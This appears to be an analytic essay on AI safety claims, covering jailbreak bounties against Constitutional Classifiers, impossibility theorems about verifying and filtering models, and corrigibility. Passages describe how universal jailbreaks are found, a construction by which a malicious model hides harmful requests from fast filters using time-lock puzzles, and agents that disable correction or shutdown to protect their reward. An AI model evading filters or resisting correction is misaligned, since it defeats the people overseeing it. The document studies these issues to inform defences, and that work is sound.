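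A radius of 0.14 allows one pixel to change by 36 of its 255 brightness levels, or 100 pixels by fewer than 4 levels each. Rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object usually changes the picture's pixels far more than that, so the certificate usually doesn't cover these changes.

The method is also poorly suited to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Standard attention layers, which let each part of the input affect how the network processes the others, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues have certified text classifiers against a limited number of edits, such as inserting, deleting or replacing a symbol, but an attacker who rewrites a whole request makes far more edits.

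## Chat-model defences and the claim that no universal jailbreak was found

No certificate covers an attacker who rewrites a whole request, so chatbot developers rely on tests and often pay outsiders to attack their systems. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a chat model to give an answer its developer meant it to withhold. A *universal jailbreak* is a single prompting method that makes a model answer all or nearly all of a set of forbidden questions, much as a universal perturbation makes an image classifier mislabel most images.

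Developers often report that testers found no universal jailbreak. A model without one can still give every forbidden answer, with different jailbreaks for different questions. The report is therefore weaker than the claim that nobody can jailbreak the model, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Three claims about jailbreaks

Let J(m, q) mean "method m makes the model answer forbidden question q", and let K be the list of methods known so far.

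| Claim | In symbols | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| No universal jailbreak: no method works on every question | ∀m ∃q not J(m, q) | One method that works on every question |
| No jailbreak at all: no method works on any question | ∀m ∀q not J(m, q) | One method that works on one question |
| No known jailbreak: the system blocks every known method | ∀m in K, ∀q not J(m, q) | One method in K that works on one question |

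"No jailbreak at all" implies the other two claims, but neither of them implies it or the other. A system may block every method in K and still be vulnerable to a universal method that nobody has tried yet. It may also have no universal jailbreak even though a method in K works on half the questions.

Suppose there are only three methods and three questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
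|---|---|---|---|
| **Method 1** | answers | refuses | refuses |
| **Method 2** | refuses | answers | refuses |
| **Method 3** | refuses | refuses | answers |

Each method fails on two questions, so none is a universal jailbreak. The model can still be jailbroken, and an attacker who knows all three methods can get all three answers by trying them in turn. If the testers counted that sequence as one method, it would be a universal jailbreak, so the claim that none was found depends on what they count as a single method.

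"No universal jailbreak" is a for-all-exists claim that for every method there is a question on which it fails, possibly a different question for each method. The corresponding exists-for-all claim is that there is at least one question on which every method fails. This would guarantee that one piece of dangerous information stays out of reach, but it is false in the table.

### The 2025 bug bounty

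In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put two filters around a chat model made by their employer, Anthropic. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off at any point. Both are language models trained on examples that another model generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. The list permits explaining school chemistry, for instance, and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.

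The team then ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and described the system's architecture to them. The team gave participants ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer.

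A language model graded each reply against a list of key points for that question, taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. A reply passed if it scored at least half as high as an average unguarded answer. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their replies had passed and could then try once more. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort from usage logs and a survey. Their estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Their abstract gives a cautious figure from the low end of that range, "over 3,000 hours".

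None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in at least half the detail the unguarded model gives. By a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as that model gives, no report answered more than five. Because attackers can combine methods, Sharma and colleagues also pooled each participant's reports. The best participant then had six answers by the stricter standard.

The result supports "no universal jailbreak" for this system, these ten questions and these attackers. It refutes "no jailbreak at all", because nine reports contained answers to more than six questions by the half-detail standard. The exists-for-all claim also fails by that standard, because four reports contained passing answers to even the most resistant question. Together, the reports contained a passing answer to every question. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring replies were less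 useful than their scores suggest, because participants had found weaknesses in the grading.

One report at first seemed to contain answers to every question. The team traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which let a little text through after the output classifier had flagged it, and did not count it against the classifiers. That is fair if the claim is about the classifiers, but a user of the deployed system would still have received the answers.

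To estimate how much an unsuccessful search rules out, suppose people discover universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of λ per hour of effort. The chance of finding none in T hours is then e^(−λT), which drops to 5% when λ = 3/T. For T = 3,000, that rate is one discovery per 1,000 hours. The bounty's result is therefore compatible with a universal jailbreak that 25 people would be expected to find in one 40-hour week, and more skilled attackers might be faster.

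The tested prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%, but Sharma and colleagues tested it on automatically generated attacks rather than in a new bounty. One system withstood human attackers and another rarely refused harmless requests and needed little extra computation, but these two existence claims don't establish that any single system did both.

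### The public test

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the project, reports 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of attempts. For five days nobody got through all eight questions. Then four participants did, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

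The remaining two also got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's criteria for a universal jailbreak. They are real examples of the attacker in the three-by-three table. If only these two had succeeded, Anthropic could have truthfully reported that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

The one success refuted the claim for the system tested. Anthropic points out that conditions favoured the attackers. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real criminal would have to try out the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in ordinary use it could have fixed them. But "no universal jailbreak" is a claim about one fixed system, so leaving the classifiers unchanged was the right way to test it, whereas patching them as attacks appear offers a different guarantee.

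### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran further bounties on a version of the earlier design and on three new ones. They used eight target questions, and an answer again passed if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. They called a method a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions.

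The main change was to replace separate classifiers for the request and the reply with an *exchange classifier*, which reads both together. This took 50% more computation. To reduce that, the next design had a small classifier screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final design, a *linear probe* does the screening. It computes a weighted sum of numbers that the chat model already produces internally, so it adds almost no computation. It passed on about 5.5% of traffic.

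| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Methods that answered all eight questions | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The earlier design did have universal jailbreaks by the half-detail standard, at least in this version, and participants took 27 hours on average to find one. The final design withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, which supports the claim of "no universal jailbreak" for the eight questions. The stronger claim of "no jailbreak at all" is false, because one high-risk vulnerability was found after 30 hours.

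The most instructive case is the two-stage design, which is closely related to the final one. Its bounty, like the one for the final design, produced no method that answered all eight questions. Yet Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this design, with much effort and automated tools. A bounty can therefore fail to find a universal jailbreak that exists.

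The evidence that the final design is harder to break than the two-stage one is also weak. If both had the same rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query, 198,000 queries would still reveal at most one about 48% of the time. Even at the earlier design's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. The savings are much better established. The final design used one-eighth as much computing as the two-stage design, and in a month-long trial on real traffic it would have refused one request in 2,000.

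### Whether a dangerous project needs many answers

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks, even though narrower ones also leak forbidden answers, because they are concerned with a person without scientific training who wants to build a weapon. Such a person needs detailed help with many separate steps and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works on only a few questions would leave them without help on most of those steps.

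The paper illustrates this with a model of a project in which every step must succeed. A fully detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step, and an answer with half the detail gives 50%. Based on the best participant's results, the paper assumes that an attacker on the guarded system gets full detail 60% of the time and half detail otherwise. The chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, so the chance of completing N independent steps is 0.77ᴺ, compared with 0.95ᴺ without safeguards.

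| Steps | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 1.2-fold |
| 10 | 60% | 7% | 8-fold |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |

Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold for 50 steps, which they calculated from random draws of the model rather than from this average. They present the model as an illustration and note that real attackers could recover from some errors by asking again.

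That qualification greatly changes the numbers. Suppose the attacker notices every failed step and can repeat it once, with an independent chance of success. The probability of completing 50 steps becomes 88% without safeguards and about 7% with them, so the safeguards reduce it 13-fold rather than 36,000-fold. The argument for targeting universal jailbreaks therefore depends heavily on attackers being unable to recognise bad answers, or on failed steps being impractical to repeat.

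Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote on his weblog during the public test that he was disappointed by the focus on a single universal jailbreak. He thought a partial jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would already show a concerning gap. The first row of the table supports his view for a harm that needs one answer, because in the model the safeguards lower the chance of success only from 95% to 77%.

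Computer security offers plausible examples of such harms, since one unknown flaw in widely used software may be enough for a serious attack. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It has four criteria: how many different tasks a method unlocks (its breadth), how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can learn of it. Assessors may raise the rating of even a narrow method if a single output is severe enough.

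In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a narrow jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classifies the jailbreak as minor because it unlocked only routine defensive work, and reports that weaker models could produce the same results. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by then, so the claim developers usually advertise, that none has been found, held throughout.

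Both arguments hold, but for different harms. When a novice needs many answers to complete a long project, a defence helps a good deal if every jailbreak fails on some of the questions, provided the novice can't get the missing answers with other jailbreaks. When a single answer could do the damage, the defence has to block that answer whichever jailbreak is used.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

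Many tests of defences use a fixed collection of attacks, K, and so test the claim "no known jailbreak" relative to that collection. A filter that only refused exact matches to prompts in K would block the whole collection but offer no protection against any other attack. Real filters generalise better than this, but a perfect score on K is not enough to distinguish them from such a filter.

Testing a filter on attacks held back from its training helps, because it can't pass by memorising them. Sharma and colleagues tested their improved version on 5,681 attempts built from material not included in its training, and the guarded system blocked over 95% of them. This is a good estimate of how often the system blocks attempts drawn in the same way. But an attacker doesn't draw at random; he looks for attempts that get through and repeats them. He may need only one success, and a 95% block rate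 could allow hundreds in that set.

An adaptive attacker, like Abelard, has the advantage of choosing after the developer has committed to a defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that none of 12 published defences withstood attackers who adapted to it, although the original papers on most of them had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Those results may all have been correct, because they came from tests against other attacks.

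Finding a universal jailbreak refutes the claim that none exists, but failing to find one in an adaptive test is evidence only about attackers whose skill, time and knowledge are similar to the testers'. A failed search is stronger evidence if the testers start with more inside knowledge than real attackers would have. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. UK AISI reports that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic in this area uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

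### What testers found in 2026

Expert testers still find universal jailbreaks, though finding them now takes much more work for some systems. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that produces them against the best-defended systems. That spring, its experts found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

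Fable 5 did better in its first tests. At its launch in June, Anthropic reported that an outside bounty of over 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak, but that UK AISI had made progress towards one in brief initial testing. By the calculation used above for the 2025 bounty, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are still consistent with a rate of about one every 330 hours. SC Media noted that the 1,000-hour bounty did yield two jailbreaks that each worked on a specific task, so a claim that there were no jailbreaks at all would have been false even at launch.

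Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks probably can't be prevented completely. Its stated goal is to make them slow and difficult enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale. This goal concerns how much effort a universal jailbreak takes rather than whether one exists, and there are signs of progress. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that UK AISI broke every system it tested, but that the time required for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

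Still, a guarantee about effort needs a uniform bound, meaning a number of hours below which *no* attacker succeeds. If one team succeeded in 7 hours, the bound can't be higher than 7, and another team may need less time. Once somebody publishes a working method, the next user may need only minutes.

Defences also differ widely between companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break. A user who can choose among the four needs only one that fails, so the relevant claim for the public is that every available model withstands the attack, and two of these four did not.

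Some newer safety claims avoid the word "universal". In the system card (a developer's safety report on a model) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic states that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. If "critical" means what it does in the company's draft scale, either this claim or "no universal jailbreak" could be true while the other is false. A universal jailbreak that is hard to discover and use could score below critical, and assessors could rate a narrow jailbreak critical because of a single output.

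OpenAI reports a refusal rate instead. Its newer model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This average doesn't show whether the 8.5% that got through came from many methods that each worked occasionally or from a few that worked nearly every time. It also doesn't reliably rank whole systems. Despite its lower refusal rate, Sol was one of the two models that withstood the attacks in FAR.AI's comparison, possibly because OpenAI also uses separate classifiers around its models.

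## Impossibility theorems about verifying and filtering AI systems

Only a proof can establish that an AI system has no flaw, because paid attackers can fail to find one that exists. Most of the published theorems that seem to rule out such proofs concern a procedure that must work for every AI system, which is far more than a developer needs to release a single system.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved the best-known of these theorems in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. It concerns *semantic* properties of programs, which depend only on what output, if any, a program gives for each input. "Never prints the launch code" is semantic, while "is under 100 lines long" is not. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it. By Rice's theorem, no single algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property, that is, stop with the correct yes or no for every program.

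The proof relies on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Suppose an algorithm H always predicted this correctly. A programmer could then write a program g that runs H on g itself, then loops forever if H predicts that g will stop and stops if H predicts that it won't. H would therefore be wrong about g. Since g is built from H, each candidate algorithm fails on a program constructed specifically for it.

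Now suppose an algorithm C could decide whether a program ever prints the launch code. Anyone could use C to find out whether a program a stops on an input i:

1. Write a new program t that first runs a on i without printing anything, and then prints the launch code.
2. Give the text of t to C, without running t.
3. If C answers that t prints the code, a stops on i. Otherwise, a runs forever.

That would solve the halting problem, so C cannot exist. The same argument works for any non-trivial semantic property. The last step of t then imitates a program that has the property if a program that never stops lacks it, and a program that lacks the property otherwise.

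With the quantifiers swapped, the claim is that for every program there is an algorithm that gives the right answer. This is true because, for any given program, either the algorithm that always answers "safe" or the one that always answers "unsafe" is right. The claim is useless, though, because it gives no way to determine which.

A developer needs neither claim, only a system that does its job and a proof that *this* system is safe. That requirement doesn't cover every system, so Rice's theorem doesn't contradict it. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses the same difference between deciding a property for any particular function and deciding it for all functions.

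Rice's theorem does imply that for every reliable proof system whose proofs a computer can check, there is a program that never prints the launch code but has no proof of this in the system. Otherwise an algorithm could run any program on more and more inputs while searching for a proof that it never prints the code, and one of the two would eventually show whether it does.

But the developer can avoid such programs. Suppose a second program runs the first, holds back its output and deletes the launch code if it appears. The combination never prints the code, and the proof takes a few lines whatever the first program does. If the first program was already safe, the combination behaves the same way. Every program that is safe in this sense therefore has an equivalent that is provably safe. This works because a computer can recognise the launch code, whereas recognising dangerous advice is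 much harder.

### The harming problem

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the same proof to harm. They imagine a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms people if the computation stops. An algorithm that could tell, for every program and input, whether the run will harm humans would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

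Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human. They assume that the machine can simulate any program, including one that harms people. This assumption already makes the machine unsafe on some inputs, so we know it isn't safe on all of them. But no algorithm can decide, for every input, whether it leads to harm. Their definition of containment also requires a controller to stop every harmful run and allow every other one. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a controller that blocks whatever it can't prove harmless, though such a controller will block some harmless runs too.

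They acknowledge that engineers verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those for train scheduling, but argue that this cannot help with a superintelligence, which would be written in a language able to express any program. That doesn't follow, because Windows device drivers are written in such languages too, and automatic tools have proved that certain driver routines always finish.

Their own comparison is with "busy beavers", the simple machines that write the most symbols before stopping. No algorithm can identify them in general, but specific cases can be solved. About 40 five-state machines were still unresolved in 2016, and in 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

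Fox adds that Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties, while many things people want from a machine depend on how it computes. For example, you can check whether a program stops within a million steps on a given input by running it for that long. Another reply to the 2021 paper came from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues that the result does not rule out practical work on safety.

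### Building systems from proved parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that the theorem holds for arbitrary systems and propose building only systems that have the desired property by construction. They start from a finite set of components proved to have the property and a finite set of ways to combine them that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. For example, a single layer of a neural network always finishes its computation, so a network with finitely many layers does too.

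Finding components and ways of combining them that preserve harmlessness is harder, because two harmless pieces of advice can be dangerous together. Melo and colleagues work through much simpler properties, such as finishing in finite time or keeping a confidence score between 0 and 1.

They also want every AI system to halt, which they argue makes its other properties decidable. If a system always halts and its input has a fixed length of L bits, a checker can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs. For a 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white picture, that would take about 40 trillion years at a billion checks per second.

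If inputs can have any length, safety can be undecidable even for programs that always halt. For example, a program could receive a number n, run another program a on a fixed input i for n steps, and print the launch code if a has stopped by then and "OK" if it hasn't. This program always halts, but it is safe for every n only if a never stops on i, which no algorithm can decide in general. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) covers a class of programs that all halt. Rice's theorem is false for this class because some semantic properties are decidable, but no algorithm can decide for every program in the class whether its output is always the same. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) identifies exactly which properties are decidable for this and similar classes.

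Melo and colleagues propose a more practical option, a gate like the one for the launch code. A judge program inspects each output and replaces it with a harmless default if it disapproves. This is an exists-for-all guarantee, because one gate makes every halting model safe by the judge's standard. As Melo and colleagues acknowledge, the whole difficulty is then in building the judge. They compare the gate to the classifiers that Anthropic tested on its chat models, which are learned judges that have not been proven correct.

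The gate also checks only one output at a time. An agent that calls a model in a loop can produce a series of outputs that are each acceptable but harmful together, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a step counter that forces the agent into a final state, or a growing time penalty on its reward. The penalty encourages the agent to stop but doesn't guarantee that it will (rewarding an agent for accepting shutdown raises further problems, which fall under corrigibility). They concede that halting makes alignment decidable, at least in principle, but doesn't make a system aligned.

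### A theorem against certificates

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, asks whether anyone could know, even in principle, that an AI system is aligned, and answers with a theorem about procedures. An alignment objective gives each system a score from 0 to 1, and a system is aligned if its score is at least 1 − δ for a stated tolerance δ. A verification procedure receives a system and returns "aligned" or "unaligned". It may have three properties:

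- *Soundness*: it certifies only aligned systems.
- *Completeness*: it certifies every aligned system, with a certificate valid for all inputs.
- *Tractability*: its running time grows at most as a power of the system's size.

Agarwal shows that no procedure can be sound, complete and tractable, though any two of these properties can be achieved together. The paper presents two theorems, that sound and complete procedures are not tractable and that sound and tractable procedures are not complete. The theorems are logically equivalent, but the arguments for them differ.

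Exact verification is NP-hard for ordinary neural networks and, by Rice's theorem, undecidable for systems that can simulate any program. Agarwal notes that the NP-hardness result applies to language models in actual use, because their context and numerical precision are limited. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, every fast verification procedure fails on some network. That network may differ between procedures, and a developer's own network may be easy to verify.

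The other argument is that a fast procedure can test only finitely many inputs, so a misaligned system could agree with an aligned one on all of them. Agarwal illustrates this with systems that output 1 when a number x between 0 and 1 exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Tests at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 cannot distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06.

But a single test at 0.05 gives the right verdict on every system in the example except the one with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal proves that, for every set of n tests, the boundary can be placed so that a sound procedure wrongly rejects a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. The proof fixes the tests before the boundary, but a tester who already knows the safety standard can choose tests to suit it. Agarwal's definition also gives the procedure the system itself, so the procedure could read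 θ directly.

The argument works against testing alone when a large model may have a hidden trigger, because testers don't know where to look. It doesn't apply to methods that analyse the network's weights. Agarwal's own experiment uses such a method, interval bound propagation, which Baader and colleagues studied. The property to verify was that the output of a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units stays at or above 0.5 on a square of inputs. The method certified this for a box that contains infinitely many inputs and covers 49% of the square, but not for the whole square.

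The failure comes from a weakness in the method, though Agarwal reads it as confirmation of the theorem. The 32 hidden units divide the plane into at most 529 regions, and the output is linear on each, so a computer could check the entire square exactly in moments.

The definition of completeness also combines two uses of "for every", one over systems and one over inputs. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that rejects some aligned *systems*, and the certificates that procedure issues can still cover every input. For example, if the last step of a network clips its output to the range from 0 to 1, a checker can confirm from that step alone that the output never leaves the range. So the title is stronger than the theorem, which still allows some systems to be certified.

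Agarwal describes three ways forward: slow but exact verification of smaller components, fast certificates for a limited range of inputs, and statistical testing that accepts some chance of certifying a bad system. Agarwal rightly recommends that every safety claim specify which of the three properties it gives up, what it covers and what it leaves out.

### Hiding a request from a filter

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters outside a model. A *prompt filter* checks the user's request and either passes it to the model or blocks it. It has to use much less computation than the model, since otherwise the developer might as well use the filter as the model.

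Their main theorem relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The solver receives two numbers, n and r, and must square r repeatedly, t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. The maker knows n's prime factors, p and q, and can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

With n = 55, r = 2 and a million squarings, the maker knows that 55 = 5 × 11 and divides 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. The remainder is 16, so the answer is the remainder when 2¹⁶ is divided by 55, which is 31. Real puzzles use values of n so large that nobody is known to be able to factor them. The cryptographic assumption is that someone without the factors cannot find the answer substantially faster than by doing the squarings one after another, even with many computers.

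Let M be any language model and G any source of varied, innocent prompts. Ball and colleagues construct a malicious model M′ and a malicious prompt source G′ as follows:

1. G′ makes a puzzle and uses its solution to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits.
2. G′ writes an ordinary prompt as G would, but uses this string wherever G would make a random choice. If G is equally likely to write "cats" or "dogs", for instance, the next bit determines which.
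3. M′ knows G, so it can work backwards from the prompt to the string. It then solves the puzzle and decrypts the request.
4. If the result is on a stored list of harmful requests, M′ answers it. Otherwise it answers the visible prompt as M would.

A filter too fast to solve the puzzle can hardly tell these prompts from innocent ones, so it must either let the malicious prompts through or block innocent ones too. The trick requires long prompts, so a strict limit on prompt length would block it. With 2,048-bit numbers, a common size in cryptography, n and r alone take up about 4,000 bits.

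### Whether the model or the filter comes first

Ball and colleagues prove three versions of the theorem for prompt filters and one for *output filters*, which also read the model's answer. The table gives the quantifier order in the formal theorems. A filter "fails" if it can barely distinguish malicious text from innocent text.

| Version | Order | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
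| Time-lock | For every M and G there are M′ and G′ such that every filter fails | Those much faster than M′ | Repeated squaring has no shortcut |
| Secret key shared by M′ and G′ | The same | All polynomial-time filters without the key | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Public key | The same | All polynomial-time filters without the matching secret key | Public-key encryption exists |
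| Output filter | For every M and measure of harm H there are M′ and H′ such that every filter fails | Those below an exponential time limit | Repeated squaring has no shortcut |

The same bad model M′ thus defeats every sufficiently fast filter, even if the attacker commits to M′ first and the defender designs a filter for it. This refutes even the for-all-exists claim that every model has some fast filter that protects it. In the time-lock version, however, M′ depends on the filter's time limit, and a slower filter that repeats the computation of M′ would find the hidden request.

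In the public-key version, the informal and formal statements of the theorem order the quantifiers differently. The informal statement puts the malicious model M′ before G, the source of innocent prompts, so a single M′ would work with every G. The formal statement lets M′ depend on G. The construction supports only this weaker order, because M′ needs G to recover the hidden string.

The output theorem is weaker than it sounds because the measure of harm also comes late in the order of quantifiers. Ball and colleagues build H′ together with M′, and H′ counts a text as harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle whose solution reveals a harmful message. So there is some standard of harm that no efficient filter can apply, but this doesn't mean that a filter must fail for the standard a developer cares about. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build if a computer can easily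 recognise the harm.

### What follows for models in use

Ball and colleagues call their models contrived, and their theorems don't imply that ordinary training produces one. But they prove that every model has a malicious twin that almost always behaves identically on innocent prompts. This matters to a company that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust, because tests with ordinary prompts could not distinguish the twin from the original. Ball and colleagues also point out that flaws which look artificial can become real. In 2016, an attacker used a seemingly contrived weakness in Ethereum contracts to steal over $60 million. The comparison fits best where someone has both the motive and the access to plant such a flaw in a model.

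Even against M′, the prompt theorems leave several defences open. M′ answers the hidden request in plain language, so an output filter could catch the answer if the harm is recognisable. A monitor that reads the model's internal computation could use the steps M′ takes to solve the puzzle. In the versions with keys, anyone who can inspect the weights may find the secret key there.

A filter could also try to destroy the hidden bits by rewriting each prompt in its own words. Ball and colleagues prove that this fails for any kind of edit that a *watermark*, a hidden statistical mark in generated text, can survive. They say that no current watermark provably survives every rewording that keeps the meaning.

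They nevertheless conclude that external filters cannot make AI systems safe, and that intelligence is inseparable from judgment. They are arguing against a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to have a "Scientist AI", which explains the world without pursuing goals, check other systems' actions. The theorems support only the narrower objection that no such checker can protect against every possible model. Whether a checker could protect against a particular model depends on how that model works.

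### What each theorem rules out and permits

| Result | Rules out | Permits |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | One algorithm that classifies every program correctly | A proof that one particular program is safe |
| Alfonseca and colleagues | A controller that stops all harmful runs of arbitrary programs and no others | A controller that also stops some harmless runs |
| Agarwal | If P ≠ NP, a fast procedure that certifies all aligned networks and no others | Fast certificates for some networks, or slow exact checks |
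| Ball and colleagues, prompt filters | A fast filter for every model | A fast filter for a particular model |
| Ball and colleagues, output filters | An efficient filter for every model and every standard of harm | A filter for a standard that a computer can check |

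## Corrigibility: accepting one correction or every correction

Developers cannot count on certifying every AI system before release, so they will have to correct some systems afterwards. An AI system is *corrigible* if it accepts correction or shutdown by humans without resisting or manipulating them. Ordinary software cannot resist a patch, but an agent that plans ahead to reach a goal may be able to. It usually also has a motive, because it is more likely to reach the goal if nobody changes it or switches it off.

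Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the informal definition on which later work builds. A corrigible agent meets at least four criteria:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the damage.
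4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

The definition requires tolerance of "many forms" of correction, without specifying the quantifiers. It could mean that for every correction there is some agent that would accept it (for-all-exists), or that there is one agent that accepts every correction (exists-for-all). Programmers need something close to the second, because they build the agent before they know what is wrong with it. If they knew which correction they would want, they could build it in from the start.

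### Three end states and a "disable" action

Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, made the difference precise in a small model. An agent acts for ten steps and then receives a reward that depends only on whether it ends in state A, B or C. Early on, humans replace its *policy*, the rule that determines what it does in each situation it can observe. The new policy takes the agent to one of these states, say A. The agent can prevent the replacement with an action called "disable". After that, nobody can correct it, and it can move to any of the three states.

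Turner calls an agent *weakly corrigible* to a correction if at least one optimal policy allows the correction, and *strictly corrigible* if no optimal policy prevents it. An optimal policy is one that earns the highest possible reward. A weakly corrigible agent may also have optimal policies that prevent the correction, so it might accept the correction or prevent it.

Suppose first that the reward doesn't depend on whether humans corrected the agent. Accepting a correction to A then earns R(A), while disabling correction earns the largest of R(A), R(B) and R(C). The agent is weakly corrigible to A exactly when R(A) is at least as large as both R(B) and R(C).

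| Rewards for A, B, C | Correction to A | Correction to B | Correction to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | weakly accepts | disables | disables |
| 1, 3, 2 | disables | weakly accepts | disables |
| 3, 3, 1 | weakly accepts | weakly accepts | disables |
| 2, 2, 2 | weakly accepts | weakly accepts | weakly accepts |

None of these agents strictly accepts any correction. After disabling, an agent can still go to A by itself and collect the same R(A), so disabling never reduces its reward.

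In the table, each correction has a reward function whose agent accepts it, so the for-all-exists claim holds in its weak form. But the agent in the first row accepts a correction to A only because A was already its best state, and it would have gone there anyway. Turner adds that such agents become rarer as the environment grows. If the rewards all differ and every ordering is equally common, a given correction suits one agent in three with three end states, and one in a thousand with a thousand.

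A reward function accepts all three corrections only if R(A), R(B) and R(C) are each at least as large as the others, which means they must be equal. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, including policies that disable the correction or wander at random. So when reward does not depend on correction, the exists-for-all claim holds only for agents with no goal.

### Paying the agent to accept correction

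The obvious repair is to make the reward depend on whether humans corrected the agent. If the agent with rewards 3, 2 and 1 gets a bonus of 5 for ending up corrected, the corrected end states are worth 8, 7 and 6. The worst of these is worth more than the best uncorrected state, so the agent never disables correction, whichever correction the humans choose. It is strictly corrigible to all three corrections and still prefers some states to others.

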